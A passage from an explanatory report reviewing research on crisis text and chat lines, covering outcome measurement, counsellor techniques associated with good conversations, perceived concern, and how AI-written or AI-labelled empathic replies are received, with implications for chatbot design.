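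Waiting times also differ. At the LGBTQI+ service, the average wait was 51 seconds for a call and under 40 seconds in either written channel. Callers gave up on 19% of calls before anyone answered, compared with about 5% of contacts in one written channel and none in the other. This may not be typical of 988 as a whole, since GAO found that answering times for texts and chats fluctuated across the network between 2022 and 2025. 988 moves unanswered calls to a backup centre after about two minutes, and unanswered texts and chats after five.

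The longer duration also makes the results harder to compare. Someone who rates their distress before and after a 50-minute chat has much more time to calm down between ratings than someone on a 12-minute call. If distress tends to fall with time regardless of counselling, the comparison will overstate how much chat helps relative to calls.

### Who did worse

Older texters benefited less than younger ones in the Crisis Text Line study. Among 14- to 24-year-olds, 42.5% felt less overwhelmed afterwards, compared with 29.4% of those aged 45 to 64. The difference was greater for suicidal thoughts, which eased in 49.3% of suicidal texters aged 14 to 24 but 15.4% of those aged 65 or over. But the figure for the oldest group is unreliable because only about 0.2% of texters were that old.

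Depressed texters benefited less too. Among suicidal texters whose answers suggested clinical depression, 49.7% felt less suicidal and 6.1% felt more suicidal. Among those below the threshold for depression, 64.3% felt less suicidal and 2.4% felt more suicidal. Texters who felt isolated also did worse, as did those who wrote often.

An hour's conversation may be enough for someone whose trouble began that evening, but not for someone who has been depressed and alone for years. Ines had failed two exams and had a sister to talk to, but a lonely man of 55 with the same suicidal thoughts might follow the conversation just as willingly and have nobody to tell afterwards. The kinds of people who did worse in this study might turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else, so chatbot makers shouldn't assume that the average result applies to these users.

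The results for children under 14 are mixed. They were more likely than 14- to 24-year-olds to find the conversation helpful (1.47 times the odds) and to feel more hopeful. But the suicidal children among them had 1.56 times the odds of feeling more suicidal at the end. For example, if 5% of suicidal 14- to 24-year-olds felt more suicidal, about 7.6% of suicidal under-14s would.

Both findings can be true because most of the children were not suicidal. A service that looked only at satisfaction would conclude that its youngest users were doing best and overlook a small group who were getting worse. The study does not explain why they got worse. Some may have been frightened by having said they felt suicidal, or worried that their parents would find out.

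Racial differences were small. Among suicidal texters, 6.8% of Black texters and 4.7% of white texters felt more suicidal afterwards, while Hispanic texters were somewhat more likely than white texters to find the conversation helpful. Perceived concern was more closely linked to the outcome than any of these characteristics.

### How much the missing answers could matter

Crisis Text Line's results come from the 22.5% of its texters who gave an opinion. The other 294,973 people in the data gave none, so the share of all texters who were helped could be anywhere from about 19%, if none of those people found the conversation helpful, to 97%, if all of them did.

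The range is about as wide for the share of suicidal texters who felt less suicidal afterwards. It runs from 10% to 93%, assuming suicidal thoughts were as common among texters who didn't respond as among those who did.

Both extremes are implausible. For more than half of all texters to have found the conversation helpful, only about 40% of the people who didn't respond would need to have found it helpful, which is less than half the rate among respondents. So the conversation probably helped most texters, at least in their own opinion.

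Gould and colleagues respond to the concern about missing answers by saying that reweighting the sample made little difference. This is less reassuring about satisfaction than about age or level of risk. The Quebec counsellors were also unsure about a third of their conversations, which is another reason for caution.

Even the 19% to 97% range leaves out two groups. Crisis Text Line didn't provide survey data on conversations of fewer than ten messages, so the study excludes anyone who gave up almost at once. People for whom it called emergency services are also missing because they never got the survey, but they are too few to change the average much.

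### Whether people would have felt better anyway

People tend to contact a crisis service when they feel worst, and someone at their lowest point will often feel a little better an hour later whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If Ines's distress varies between four and nine out of ten over an evening, and she writes to Mark when it reaches nine, her next rating will probably be lower even if he doesn't help.

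A trial led by Frey, included in the review by Spahn and colleagues, tested a mental health website for men. The researchers screened all 421 participants for depression and suicide risk and gave them information about support services, but sent only half to the website. Suicidal thoughts decreased in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Without the second group, the researchers might well have credited the website with the improvement.

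A Dutch study of chat had a similar result. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved by Training* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) compared chats by counsellors at the 113 service before and after they were trained in a different method. Visitors had fewer suicidal thoughts and felt less trapped after the chat, and they improved equally with both methods. Both methods may work, or visitors may have benefited from something common to both, such as having a listener or an hour to calm down.

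The best evidence that crisis conversations themselves make a difference comes from phone calls. In a study that Hoffberg and colleagues describe, Gould and others introduced a suicide intervention course across the Lifeline network, with some counsellors taking it earlier than others. Observers monitored 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009. Callers who reached a counsellor who had taken the course had 1.74 times the odds of seeming less suicidal by the end. For example, if 40% of callers improved with counsellors who hadn't taken it, about 54% would improve with those who had.

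The passage of time can't easily explain that difference, since time passed for both groups of callers. The result shows that what a counsellor does can matter, at least on the phone. It doesn't show how much better an ordinary conversation is than none, and the effect may not carry over to text.

How long any benefit lasts is also uncertain. In the 2025 telephone study, 40.8% of callers had suicidal thoughts again before the interview. An earlier study of Lifeline callers found a similar share, 43.2%, although callers' hopelessness and psychological pain continued to decrease in the weeks after the call. A call may still have helped if it got someone through a dangerous night before the thoughts returned. The studies of texters described here stop when the conversation ends, so they can't show how often suicidal thoughts return.

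### The state of the research

Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed the research up to May 2018 and found 33 studies of crisis lines with usable outcomes. Three included chat and none covered SMS. The reviewers judged 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias and concluded that high-quality evidence was lacking.

The review by Spahn and colleagues is more positive. It covers 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, including nine on telephone lines and seven on text. Distress or suicidal thoughts fell in all the studies of text conversations with counsellors. The exception among the text services was a moderated Dutch forum where suicidal people wrote to each other. Of the 106 users surveyed, 35% felt better, 53% felt no change and 12% felt worse, so having somewhere to write about suicidal thoughts is evidently not enough to help most people who have them.

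The review calls the evidence for crisis conversations "robust", which seems too strong. The results are consistent, but natural recovery can look like an effect of the service in every study that lacks a comparison group. The review labels four of its 24 studies as randomised trials, but none of these tested a crisis conversation. The reviewers did not formally grade the studies' quality, and they acknowledge that observational research cannot establish cause and effect. They also searched only for research on adults and did not include the large Crisis Text Line study.

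This evidence is encouraging for the counselling view but incomplete. It gives chatbot makers good reason to study how counsellors work, but they can't use it to estimate reliably how much distress a chatbot would relieve by imitating them.

### A trial that would deny nobody help

Researchers can't ethically turn suicidal people away at random, but they can use the delays that already happen when more people write than counsellors can answer. A service could keep answering the most urgent texters first and choose at random among those who appear to be at equally low risk. Some would reach a counsellor at once and others perhaps 20 minutes later, with a supervisor watching the queue for signs of danger.

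Everyone would rate their distress when they first wrote and again 20 minutes later, when the first group would have talked to a counsellor and the second would be about to. Time would be the more likely explanation if distress fell equally in both groups, but if it fell much further in the first, most of that group's improvement would be due to the conversation. The trial would have to run only in busy periods, so that no one waited longer than they would have without it.

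The trial would not need to be very large. About 1,100 answers in each group would usually be enough to distinguish an improvement in 46% of texters from an improvement in 40%. Even if only 22.5% answered, as in Gould's study, the trial would need fewer than 10,000 texters, and Crisis Text Line has 1.5 million conversations a year. But the trial would leave out the most urgent cases, so its result might not apply to them.

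To measure lasting effects, a service could introduce new training or a follow-up message at its centres in random order, as the Lifeline did with its course. Texters who agreed would answer a few questions one week and one month later. At least one trial has delayed help for suicidal people. A Dutch team led by van Spijker randomly assigned 236 people to start an online self-help programme at once or go on a waiting list, and found a small but significant reduction in suicidal thoughts among those who started at once.

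Researchers could also use the queue to test a chatbot. They would randomly assign consenting adults in the queue to either the usual automatic message or a chatbot conversation monitored by a trained person. Everyone would then talk to a human counsellor, no later than they otherwise would have. If the chatbot group were calmer than the others when the counsellor arrived, and no more of them had left the queue, that would be direct evidence that a chatbot can help for at least 20 minutes.

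## What counsellors do in conversations that go well

To learn which counsellor techniques might help, researchers have compared conversations that ended well with ones that ended badly, mostly at Crisis Text Line, and found several differences. But technique also depends on the texter, since it is easier to write a thoughtful, hopeful message to someone who is already calming down.

### Replies that fit the person

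*Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) studied 80,885 Crisis Text Line conversations from November 2013 to November 2014. The service asked texters afterwards whether they felt better, the same or worse, and 15,555 answered. The researchers counted only "better" as a success. Among the 113 counsellors with enough rated conversations, they compared the 40 with the highest success rates (66% to 86%) to the 40 with the lowest (42% to 59%).

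The two groups dealt with similar problems, worked similar shifts and handled about two conversations at a time. To compare their techniques, the researchers grouped texters who first described their situations in nearly identical words, then looked at what the counsellors wrote next.

| Counsellor's next reply | More successful counsellors | Less successful counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 16 words | 12 words |
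| Checks understanding | 12.6% | 4.1% |
| Asks about suicide | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Thanks the texter | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Uses a hedge, such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| Shows surprise | 3.3% | 2.8% |

Every difference except the last was statistically significant. To check understanding, a counsellor might start a sentence with "that sounds like" and say what they think the texter means, without adding advice. This lets the texter correct a misunderstanding. Checking should matter most when the first message is short. Texters who began with a short account were less likely to feel better at the end.

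The more successful counsellors also used fewer stock replies. The researchers measured this by counting how many other counsellors' replies each one resembled.

None of these habits alone can explain most of the difference in success rates. The more successful counsellors checked understanding more often, by 8.5 percentage points of their replies, but their success rate in these conversations was 19 points higher. Even if every extra check had turned a failure into a success, more than half of the gap would remain.

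The researchers also believe that good counsellors adapt. They divided each conversation into fifths and measured how much the wording of more and less successful counsellors differed between conversations that ended well and those that ended badly. The difference grew as conversations went on, and it grew more among the successful counsellors, perhaps because they noticed trouble and tried something else. Alternatively, counsellors who seldom fail may fail only with texters in unusual difficulty, to whom anyone would write differently.

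*Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* (Schwab-Reese, 2024) examines 314 text and chat conversations from the US National Child Abuse Hotline. The least satisfied users received more statements meant to build rapport than the most satisfied users did, in conversations of about the same length. These statements were often vague, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", or repeated the person's own phrasing. In the successful conversations, counsellors were more specific, as in "I am sorry to hear Mama is sick."

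A specific reply can also go slightly beyond what the person has said. One young person described caregivers who screamed at them and insulted their gender identity and sexual orientation. They had not mentioned being unhappy, but the counsellor replied that it must be hard to be happy living with people who behaved like that. The young person then disclosed active suicidal thoughts.

Schwab-Reese suggests that tailored replies build rapport quickly, so counsellors need fewer of them. But counsellors may also keep offering sympathy when their first kind words get a flat answer, which would make the extra sympathy a result of the conversation going badly rather than the cause. The groups were too small for statistical tests to help decide between these explanations.

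### When to move from listening to problem-solving

Crisis services teach two broad styles of helping. In active listening, the counsellor reflects and validates what the person says, so that they feel understood and find their own way forward. In collaborative problem-solving, the counsellor gathers information and works out possible next steps with the person. Older findings from phone lines conflict on which is better. The results favoured listening in a 1997 study by Brian Mishara and Marc Daigle, but problem-solving in a 2007 study by Mishara and another team.

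The two styles may help at different times. In Althoff's study, the more successful counsellors moved on sooner from the texter's introduction of the problem and spent more of the conversation on solutions. The comparison covered only conversations of 40 to 60 messages, so the difference does not simply reflect conversation length.

In *How the helping process unfolds for clients in suicidal crises* (2021), Cox, Wojcik and colleagues followed this shift turn by turn in 269 chats with suicidal adults at a crisis centre in British Columbia. All were first-time users whose chats lasted at least half an hour. Research assistants used the transcripts to class 202 chats as resolved, for instance because the person was clearly less suicidal or distressed. They classed the other 67 as unresolved because the distress had clearly not eased, or because the person refused a referral, said the chat had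 not helped or left despite the counsellor's protests.

Other coders sorted everything the counsellors wrote into listening, such as reflecting a feeling, or problem-solving, which included advice, information and closed questions. Mark's question about whether Ines had a plan would count as problem-solving.

At the start, listening made up 88% of what counsellors wrote in the resolved chats and 84% in the unresolved ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the resolved chats, counsellors kept moving towards problem-solving, until listening made up only 9% by the end of the longest chats. In the unresolved chats, this shift slowed and then stopped at around turn 60, with listening at 40%. Listening then rose slightly, to 46%.

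This return to listening is the study's best-known result, but it rests on very few conversations. The average chat had 31 turns, and turn 60 is about two standard deviations beyond that, so probably only a handful of the 67 unresolved chats lasted that long. The two groups look much more alike at turn 30, where the published curves imply that listening made up roughly 46% of what counsellors wrote in resolved chats and 51% in unresolved ones.

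Cox and colleagues suggest that counsellors in the unresolved chats may have turned to solutions too early, noticed the strain in the relationship and gone back to repair it. They add that clients also influence the course of a chat. A person who feels hopeless may reject every suggestion, which leaves the counsellor little to do but listen. The definition of success also favours problem-solving somewhat, because a person can refuse a referral only if the counsellor has offered one, and counsellors tend to do so when the conversation has reached a suitable point.

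### Looking back and moving forwards

Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations*, measured a similar balance at Crisis Text Line on a much larger scale. Their software identifies whether a counsellor's phrase addresses what the texter has already said or moves the conversation forwards, without needing hand-labelled messages.

The method is to compare what usually comes before a phrase with what usually comes after it. When counsellors ask whether a texter has "confided to anyone", the messages before the question vary widely, but the replies are much alike and tend to mention a friend or a sister. The question therefore steers texters towards a particular kind of answer. By contrast, "sounds frustrating" nearly always follows an account of something frustrating, and almost anything can come next.

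The software turns each texter's message into a list of numbers representing its content. It then calculates how widely the messages before a phrase are spread around their average, does the same for the messages after it, and subtracts the second figure from the first:

orientation = spread of the messages before − spread of the messages after

For example, a phrase with a spread of 0.8 before and 0.5 after would score +0.3 and count as moving forwards. If those figures were reversed, it would score −0.3 and count as looking back.

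Across 234,433 conversations, counsellors increasingly moved the discussion forwards as it went on, as their training recommends. When a texter might be suicidal, counsellors moved forwards sooner because they had to ask about risk. In the longest conversations, they pushed forwards less strongly, which may mean the conversations had stalled.

Yet texters were more likely to rate a conversation as helpful if the counsellor looked back more and pushed forwards less. This seems to conflict with the results of Althoff's and Cox's teams, though different definitions of success probably explain part of the conflict. Althoff's texters said whether they felt better, and Cox's coders looked for less distress or an accepted referral, whereas a texter may call a conversation helpful simply because someone understood. A counsellor can also look back and push forwards in the same message, by acknowledging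 how hard the week has been and then asking who else knows about it. The safest reading is that listening should come first and continue during problem-solving.

### When the next reply matters most

Some replies matter more than others. In *Hanging in the Balance*, Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025) tried to find the moments when a texter might stay or leave depending on what the counsellor writes next. They borrowed the idea of suspense from economics. A chess position, for example, is suspenseful if the likely winner depends heavily on the next move.

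Each time the texter writes, the researchers use a language model trained on the service's conversations to produce ten replies that a counsellor might send. A second model estimates, for each reply, how likely the texter is to abandon the conversation. The researchers then calculate the variance of the ten estimates, which measures how far they lie from their average.

Suppose Mark has ten possible replies to one of Ines's messages. For five of them, the estimated chance that she will leave is 20%, and for the other five it is 60%. The average is 40%, every estimate is 20 points away from it, and the variance is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. If the estimate were 40% for all ten replies, the variance would be zero, and Mark's choice would make little difference to whether she stayed.

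The researchers tried this on 1,000 conversations, half of which texters had abandoned and half of which they had finished, rating the counsellor as helpful. Counsellors took 7.5 seconds longer to reply at the most pivotal moments than at the least pivotal ones. Their replies were not longer, so they may have sensed that these replies needed more care. Pivotal messages often expressed uncertainty or asked for guidance, as in "What should I do now?"

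At pivotal moments, the counsellor's actual reply tended to lower the estimated chance of the texter leaving in the successful conversations and to raise it in the abandoned ones. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil say that this does not establish cause. Some of this pattern would appear even if the counsellors' replies had no effect. Their forecasting model is right 73% of the time, so its estimates must move towards the real ending at some point, and they probably move most where they are least stable.

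A message can also signal danger without being pivotal. One of the least pivotal messages came from a texter who had been planning to do something for at least a week. A supervisor would want to know about that message at once, but the method ranked it low because the choice of reply hardly changed the forecast of whether the texter would stay. Any service that used such software to call in a supervisor would need a separate check for danger.

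### How distress changes from message to message

In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced emotion through 2,478 Crisis Text Line conversations about grief with texters who identified as Black. They used a language model to give each message one of 37 emotion labels, such as hopeless, numb or grateful, and grouped the labels as negative, neutral or positive.

After a negative message, the texter's next message was also negative 84% of the time, which implies an average run of about six negative messages. Even so, 71% of texters ended with a positive emotion, though 91% had begun with a negative one. When the researchers sorted the conversations by how distress rose and fell, about a fifth showed early relief, about a fifth showed no relief, and the rest improved late or gradually.

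The team also looked at how the texter's distress changed straight after each kind of reply. It fell after counsellors gave information, made suggestions or offered reassurance, and rose slightly after they asked a question or restated what the texter had said. Gong and colleagues warn against concluding from this that a chatbot should give more information and ask fewer questions. A question often invites the person to describe something painful, and they may need to do that before they can feel better.

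Counsellors also tend to give information late in a conversation, when the texter may already be calmer, and texters usually say thank you for a link, which the software would classify as a positive emotion. The high share of happy endings is doubtful for a similar reason, and also because the researchers knew the texters' race only from an optional survey after the conversation, so the data probably leave out people who left in anger. The model also made clear mistakes, such as labelling one lonely texter, who wrote in African American Language, as hopeful.

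### Learning from conversations that went badly

In *Adapting from Downturns*, Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026) tested whether counsellors improve with practice. They studied Crisis Text Line counsellors who had each handled at least 125 conversations. A language model scored how well each conversation ended, from one to five, and the researchers compared each counsellor's first 50 conversations with their latest 50. Counsellors improved on average, but 36% did not improve.

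To see what the counsellors who improved had learned, the team took each counsellor's early conversations that ended badly and found the reply after which the forecast worsened most. They called this moment a downturn. They then looked for a similar moment later in the same counsellor's career and used a language model to summarise what had changed.

Early on, one counsellor who improved told a suicidal texter how brave they were for being open, then asked for their first name. Later, in a similar situation, the same counsellor offered support and asked what had happened recently to make the texter feel this way. Another counsellor, who did not improve, was warm and reassuring in early replies but later became more distant and mostly asked questions.

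Both counsellors asked more direct questions as time went on, so questions alone can't explain the difference. The first counsellor kept expressing care while finding out more, and the second became less warm.

The researchers also tried to predict which counsellors would improve, using only each one's first 50 conversations. They chose 1,488 counsellors, half from the quarter who improved most and half from the quarter who improved least, and paired them so that both halves started out equally successful. Their best model was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model given the counsellors' messages from all their early conversations, instead of their responses to downturns, was right only 56.9% of the time. The moments a counsellor handles badly therefore seem to hold more information about their progress than the rest of their work, though still not much.

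Counsellors get no feedback on which reply made a conversation worse, and neither do chatbots when a user closes the window.

### Easy conversations and good technique

The studies so far mostly show which techniques accompany good endings. In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) give two reasons why a technique might accompany a good ending without causing it.

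Some counsellors get easier conversations. At Crisis Text Line, 75% of conversations between midnight and 6 a.m. reached a proper close, compared with 68% between noon and 6 p.m. A counsellor who worked only nights could therefore close seven percentage points more of their conversations than an equally skilled colleague who worked afternoons. If night counsellors also wrote longer messages, long messages would appear to keep texters from leaving even if they had no effect.

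Texters also influence how counsellors write. For example, counsellors say "you're welcome" after a texter thanks them, and grateful texters tend to be satisfied. Training counsellors to say it more often would not make texters more satisfied.

The first problem can be written as a sum:

observed difference between two counsellors = difference they would make with the same texters + difference between the texters they actually got

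By the time of this study, Crisis Text Line assigned texters to counsellors at random within a shift, which on average evens out differences between the texters each counsellor receives. In Althoff's earlier data, counsellors had picked texters from a queue. Because counsellors choose their shifts, Zhang and colleagues compared them only with others who had worked in the same six-hour block, on the same weekday and in the same three-month period.

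They dealt with the second problem by measuring each counsellor's technique in the even-numbered conversations and the outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. A cheerful texter in the second conversation might make the counsellor write more cheerfully, but could not affect the rating that a different texter gave the third conversation.

When the researchers applied both corrections to the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors, some promising findings shrank or disappeared. Counsellors who had longer conversations had seemed better at keeping texters to the end, but this was mostly because abandoned conversations are short by definition. Counsellors who wrote more positively had seemed to get better results, but that link was largely due to circumstances. Writing longer messages and echoing the texter's words still looked promising for helpfulness ratings.

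Althoff and colleagues found that more successful counsellors used wording less similar to the texter's, which seems to contradict the result on echoing. But they looked at the reply to the first account of the problem, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over all of a counsellor's messages, and the two studies used different survey questions. Both results are compatible with the pattern at the child-abuse hotline, where good replies referred to a detail without repeating the sentence it came from.

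These habits modestly predict a counsellor's future ratings. Given two counsellors on the same shift, a model using their past habits picked the one who would get better ratings 56.6% of the time. A model using only their past ratings was somewhat less accurate, at 53.1%. The habits barely predicted which counsellor would have more conversations that closed properly, with 50.8% accuracy.

Even this careful design estimates the effect of getting a counsellor who tends to write longer messages, not the effect of the length itself. Such a counsellor may also read more carefully or care more about the work. A service could use the result to decide who should take more conversations, but telling the other counsellors to write more might achieve nothing.

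The same caution applies to measures of volume and speed. Côté and Mishara found more planning in longer exchanges, but this may only be because texters who were ready to plan stayed longer. Sindahl's team studied the number of messages, the delay before replies and the waiting time at the Danish children's helpline. A slow reply there could mean that the counsellor was overloaded, or was thinking hard about a difficult message, as counsellors seem to do at pivotal moments.

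### What happened when a service changed the method

The most direct way to test whether a technique helps is to change it, as the Dutch 113 service did in the training study by Janssen and colleagues. The new method was motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. The study covered 756 visitors and 55 counsellors and found no difference between the old and new methods.

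The study was not randomised, so differences between the two groups of visitors could have hidden a small benefit. Training also doesn't guarantee that counsellors change what they write, particularly when the method takes skill to use well. Still, motivational interviewing has worked for many health behaviours but made no detectable difference here. A plausible technique that has succeeded elsewhere may add little to a conversation that is already reasonably good.

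The suicide intervention course for the Lifeline's phone counsellors, by contrast, did seem to improve results. The two findings are consistent if counsellors need a sound method for talking about suicide but the choice of method matters less. They may also differ because one study covered calls and the other covered chats.

### Two replies to Ines

Ines began by writing about her failed exams and her parents. One counsellor might answer, "I'm so sorry to hear that. That must be really hard. Have you thought about emailing your tutor?" Another might write, "It sounds like the exams are bad enough, and hiding them from your parents makes it worse. Is that right, or is something else weighing on you more?"

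The sympathy in the first reply is kind but would suit almost any bad news. The question about the tutor is reasonable, and Ines later thinks of it herself, but it comes too early. It treats the exams as the whole problem, and she may politely answer it without ever mentioning that she thinks everyone would be better off without her.

The second reply rephrases two details from Ines's message as a guess and invites her to correct it. It also allows for the possibility of a more serious problem. It is about ten words longer than the first, and the extra words contain information about Ines.

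Later in the conversation, when Ines has said that her sister is still awake, the better reply is "What would you like to tell her first?" This moves the conversation on while leaving the choice to Ines, whereas another reflection on how lonely the evening has been would only delay a talk with her sister that might help. If Ines had said at the start that she was in danger, the counsellor would have had to ask about that immediately, before any gradual shift from listening to problem-solving.

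No study has shown that someone like Ines feels better after the second reply than after the first. The argument for the second reply is that it avoids several habits associated with poor results, takes no extra effort and is unlikely to do harm.

### What a chatbot could copy

A chatbot can easily refer to the details of a message, check that it has understood and hold back advice until it knows what is wrong. It can then help the person choose a next step. Referring to the details of a message has the best support of these behaviours, because it appears in studies of two different services and fits the results on echoing that held up under the stricter test. The evidence for checking understanding, shifting from listening to problem-solving, thanking people and hedging is only correlational. These are still sensible defaults, since counsellors' training recommends most of them and they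 carry little risk.

Counsellors can also give information that is specific to the person's situation. Gong and colleagues had language models write imaginary crisis conversations and compared them with real ones. In one real conversation, the volunteer told a bereaved parent about an online community for people in the same situation. In the model-written example, the counsellor suggested 988 or a hospital emergency department. A chatbot could do what the volunteer did if it had a reliable list of services and used what the person had already told it.

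It would be a mistake for chatbots to copy some of the other findings. A chatbot that tried to sound positive would be imitating what often happens when a texter is easy to help. The finding about longer messages also doesn't transfer well. The better counsellors in Althoff's study wrote 16-word messages instead of 12-word ones, and most chatbots already write far more than that. Texters may also value a longer message as a sign of attention because it takes effort from a volunteer with two conversations open, whereas a chatbot can produce one without effort.

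A company could also use the method for finding pivotal moments to choose replies, by having its chatbot draft ten and send the one with the lowest estimated chance that the user leaves. At a crisis service this might be reasonable, because a texter who vanishes halfway through could be in danger. But a chatbot conversation has no natural closing point, so the same goal would reward the chatbot for keeping Ines typing when she would do better to talk to her sister. A better goal would be for her to feel calmer and to have spoken to someone by the next day.

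An experiment could separate the effect of counsellors' technique from the effect of circumstances. In a random selection of conversations with lower-risk texters, reply-suggesting software like Open Up's could suggest a sentence that reflects a specific detail and checks the counsellor's understanding. Counsellors could ignore the suggestion. The researchers would compare all the conversations that received the suggestion with all those that didn't, whatever the counsellor sent. Comparing only the conversations in which counsellors followed the suggestion would mix the two effects again, because counsellors might follow it more often when the texter was easy to talk to.

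The same trial could test when to turn to next steps. The software would suggest doing so after about ten messages for half of the texters in each group, again chosen at random, and after about twenty for the other half. Every texter would count towards both comparisons, so testing both techniques would need no more survey answers than testing one.

Researchers could then repeat the trial with a chatbot and consenting adults, with a trained person standing by. If specific replies helped people in both trials, the benefit would come from the wording itself, and developers could copy it with some confidence. If those replies helped only when a counsellor sent them, the benefit would depend on the reader knowing that a person had written them.

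## Whether feeling cared for depends on a human

A caring sentence may help because of what it says, or because the reader believes someone chose to write it. Texters who feel that their counsellor cares report much better conversations, but either explanation could account for this. Psychologists have tried to separate the two by changing who people think wrote a reply.

### The strongest link with a good outcome

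In the year that Gould and colleagues studied, 84% of the Crisis Text Line users who rated their counsellor's concern agreed somewhat or strongly that the counsellor was genuinely concerned. Their answers correlated strongly with their ratings of the conversation.

| "My counsellor was genuinely concerned" | Found the conversation helpful | Felt more hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 98.1% | 62.0% |
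| Somewhat agree | 88.4% | 38.4% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 61.3% | 18.9% |
| Somewhat disagree | 34.2% | 11.5% |
| Strongly disagree | 14.5% | 8.9% |

Gould's team summarise the link with helpfulness as an odds ratio of about 24. They compared texters who agreed that the counsellor was concerned about them with everyone else. The published figures imply that about 95% of the first group found the conversation helpful, compared with about 45% of the second. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds were about 19.5 to 1 in the first group and 0.8 to 1 in the second. The first odds are about 24 times the second, but texters who perceived concern were only about twice as likely to find the conversation helpful.

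Even that difference may exaggerate the effect of concern, because the same person answered both questions in one short survey. Someone who leaves a conversation relieved will tend to rate both the counsellor and the conversation well, and someone who leaves angry may rate both poorly.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 85% of texters leave pleased and say yes to each question 97% of the time, while the other 15% leave displeased and say yes to each 25% of the time. Within each group, answers to the two questions are independent. Of 1,000 texters, about 809 say yes to both questions, 85 say no to both, and 106 say yes to only one. The odds ratio is about 25, even though concern has no effect on helpfulness in this example.

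The real texters may well have been pleased because they felt cared for. If so, concern matters a great deal. The link is also weaker for changes in feeling, with an odds ratio of 7.2 for becoming more hopeful, though these answers come from the same survey.

Isolated texters were less likely than others to perceive concern (82% compared with 88%), and so were depressed texters. Counsellors may have found it harder to connect with them. People who feel left out may also see indifference in a message that would comfort somebody else, so perceived concern probably depends partly on the reader.

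### Wording and perceived concern

Buda, Tripodi and colleagues (2024), in *Crisis counselor language and perceived genuine concern in crisis conversations*, studied which wording was associated with these ratings. The researchers, who worked at Crisis Text Line, had ratings for 404,017 conversations. They measured 140 features, such as message length, reading level, speed of reply and positive tone, then trained a model on 50,000 of the conversations to predict whether the texter had perceived concern.

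Texters perceived more concern when counsellors sounded positive and affirmed them, for instance by telling them they should be proud of something. They perceived less when the counsellor's mood was far from their own, or when the counsellor wrote much more than they did, used more difficult language or fell behind their pace. They also gave lower ratings to counsellors who talked about themselves, even in remarks such as "I've also been in situations where", which a counsellor might use to create closeness.

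Crisis Text Line gives its counsellors a bank of template phrases. Conversations with more of these phrases got lower ratings, in line with young adults' complaints about scripted replies, but the difference is small. In this data, 86% of texters perceived concern. Increasing template use by one standard deviation, a typical difference between conversations, would lower that share to about 85%, while increasing the counsellor's positive tone by one standard deviation would raise it to about 90%.

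Crisis Text Line's *Spotlight on Genuine Concern in Text-based Crisis Conversations*, a summary for general readers, advises counsellors to match the texter as much as possible and avoid overusing templates. It adds that the service has not evaluated whether the differences are large enough to matter clinically. Buda and colleagues also warn that counsellors may sound more positive because the texter already feels better.

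The model had a balanced accuracy of 66%, compared with about 51% for guessing. This measure gives equal weight to texters who perceived concern and those who didn't. Much of what makes a texter feel cared for therefore lies outside these features, perhaps in wording that the software can't measure or in the texter's mood and beliefs.

A chatbot can match a user's length and tone, but it may follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave replies from three language models average empathy scores of 4.1 to 4.2, compared with 3.7 for replies by people. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the crisis-line result, because a formula is hard to spot in a single reply, while a texter who gets fifteen messages from one counsellor may start to notice it.

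### The same words with a different label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak separately tested the effects of a reply's words and of the recipient's belief about who wrote it in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this* (2024). People described a difficult situation in their lives, and either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant wrote a reply. The researchers told some recipients that a person had written it and others that Bing Chat had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

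People felt more heard by replies an AI had written, but less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. In *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics course page that reanalyses the data from 455 recipients, AI-written replies averaged 5.74 on a seven-point scale and human-written ones 5.17. Replies labelled as human averaged 5.81 and those labelled as AI 5.13. The label's effect was about the same whoever had written the reply. With truthful labels, the two effects nearly cancel out, so people felt about as heard by a chatbot as by a stranger. The AI label reduced people's sense of connection with the writer even more, by 0.93 points.

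In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people. They used only AI-written replies and varied whether they attributed them to a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive after reading them, when they believed a human had written them. This difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. People who suspected that AI had helped the supposed human also perceived less empathy.

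Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first of these studies with a newer model. Participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply, supposedly from either an AI or another participant. In the final sample of 272 people, those who believed a human had written the reply gave ratings 0.47 standard deviations higher on average than those who believed an AI had, compared with 0.34 in the original study. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the human group would give the higher rating about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect. Suspecting that AI had helped write the reply made no significant difference in this smaller study.

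The label effect probably arises because people think AI can't feel or care, and Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that these qualities make social support effective. But Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, conclude that perceived empathy depends mainly on the language rather than on who people think wrote it. In two experiments, 1,141 participants read advice to a friend facing a break-up, written by people or by GPT-4. They rated the AI-written advice higher for quality, understanding and motivation to help, regardless of its label.

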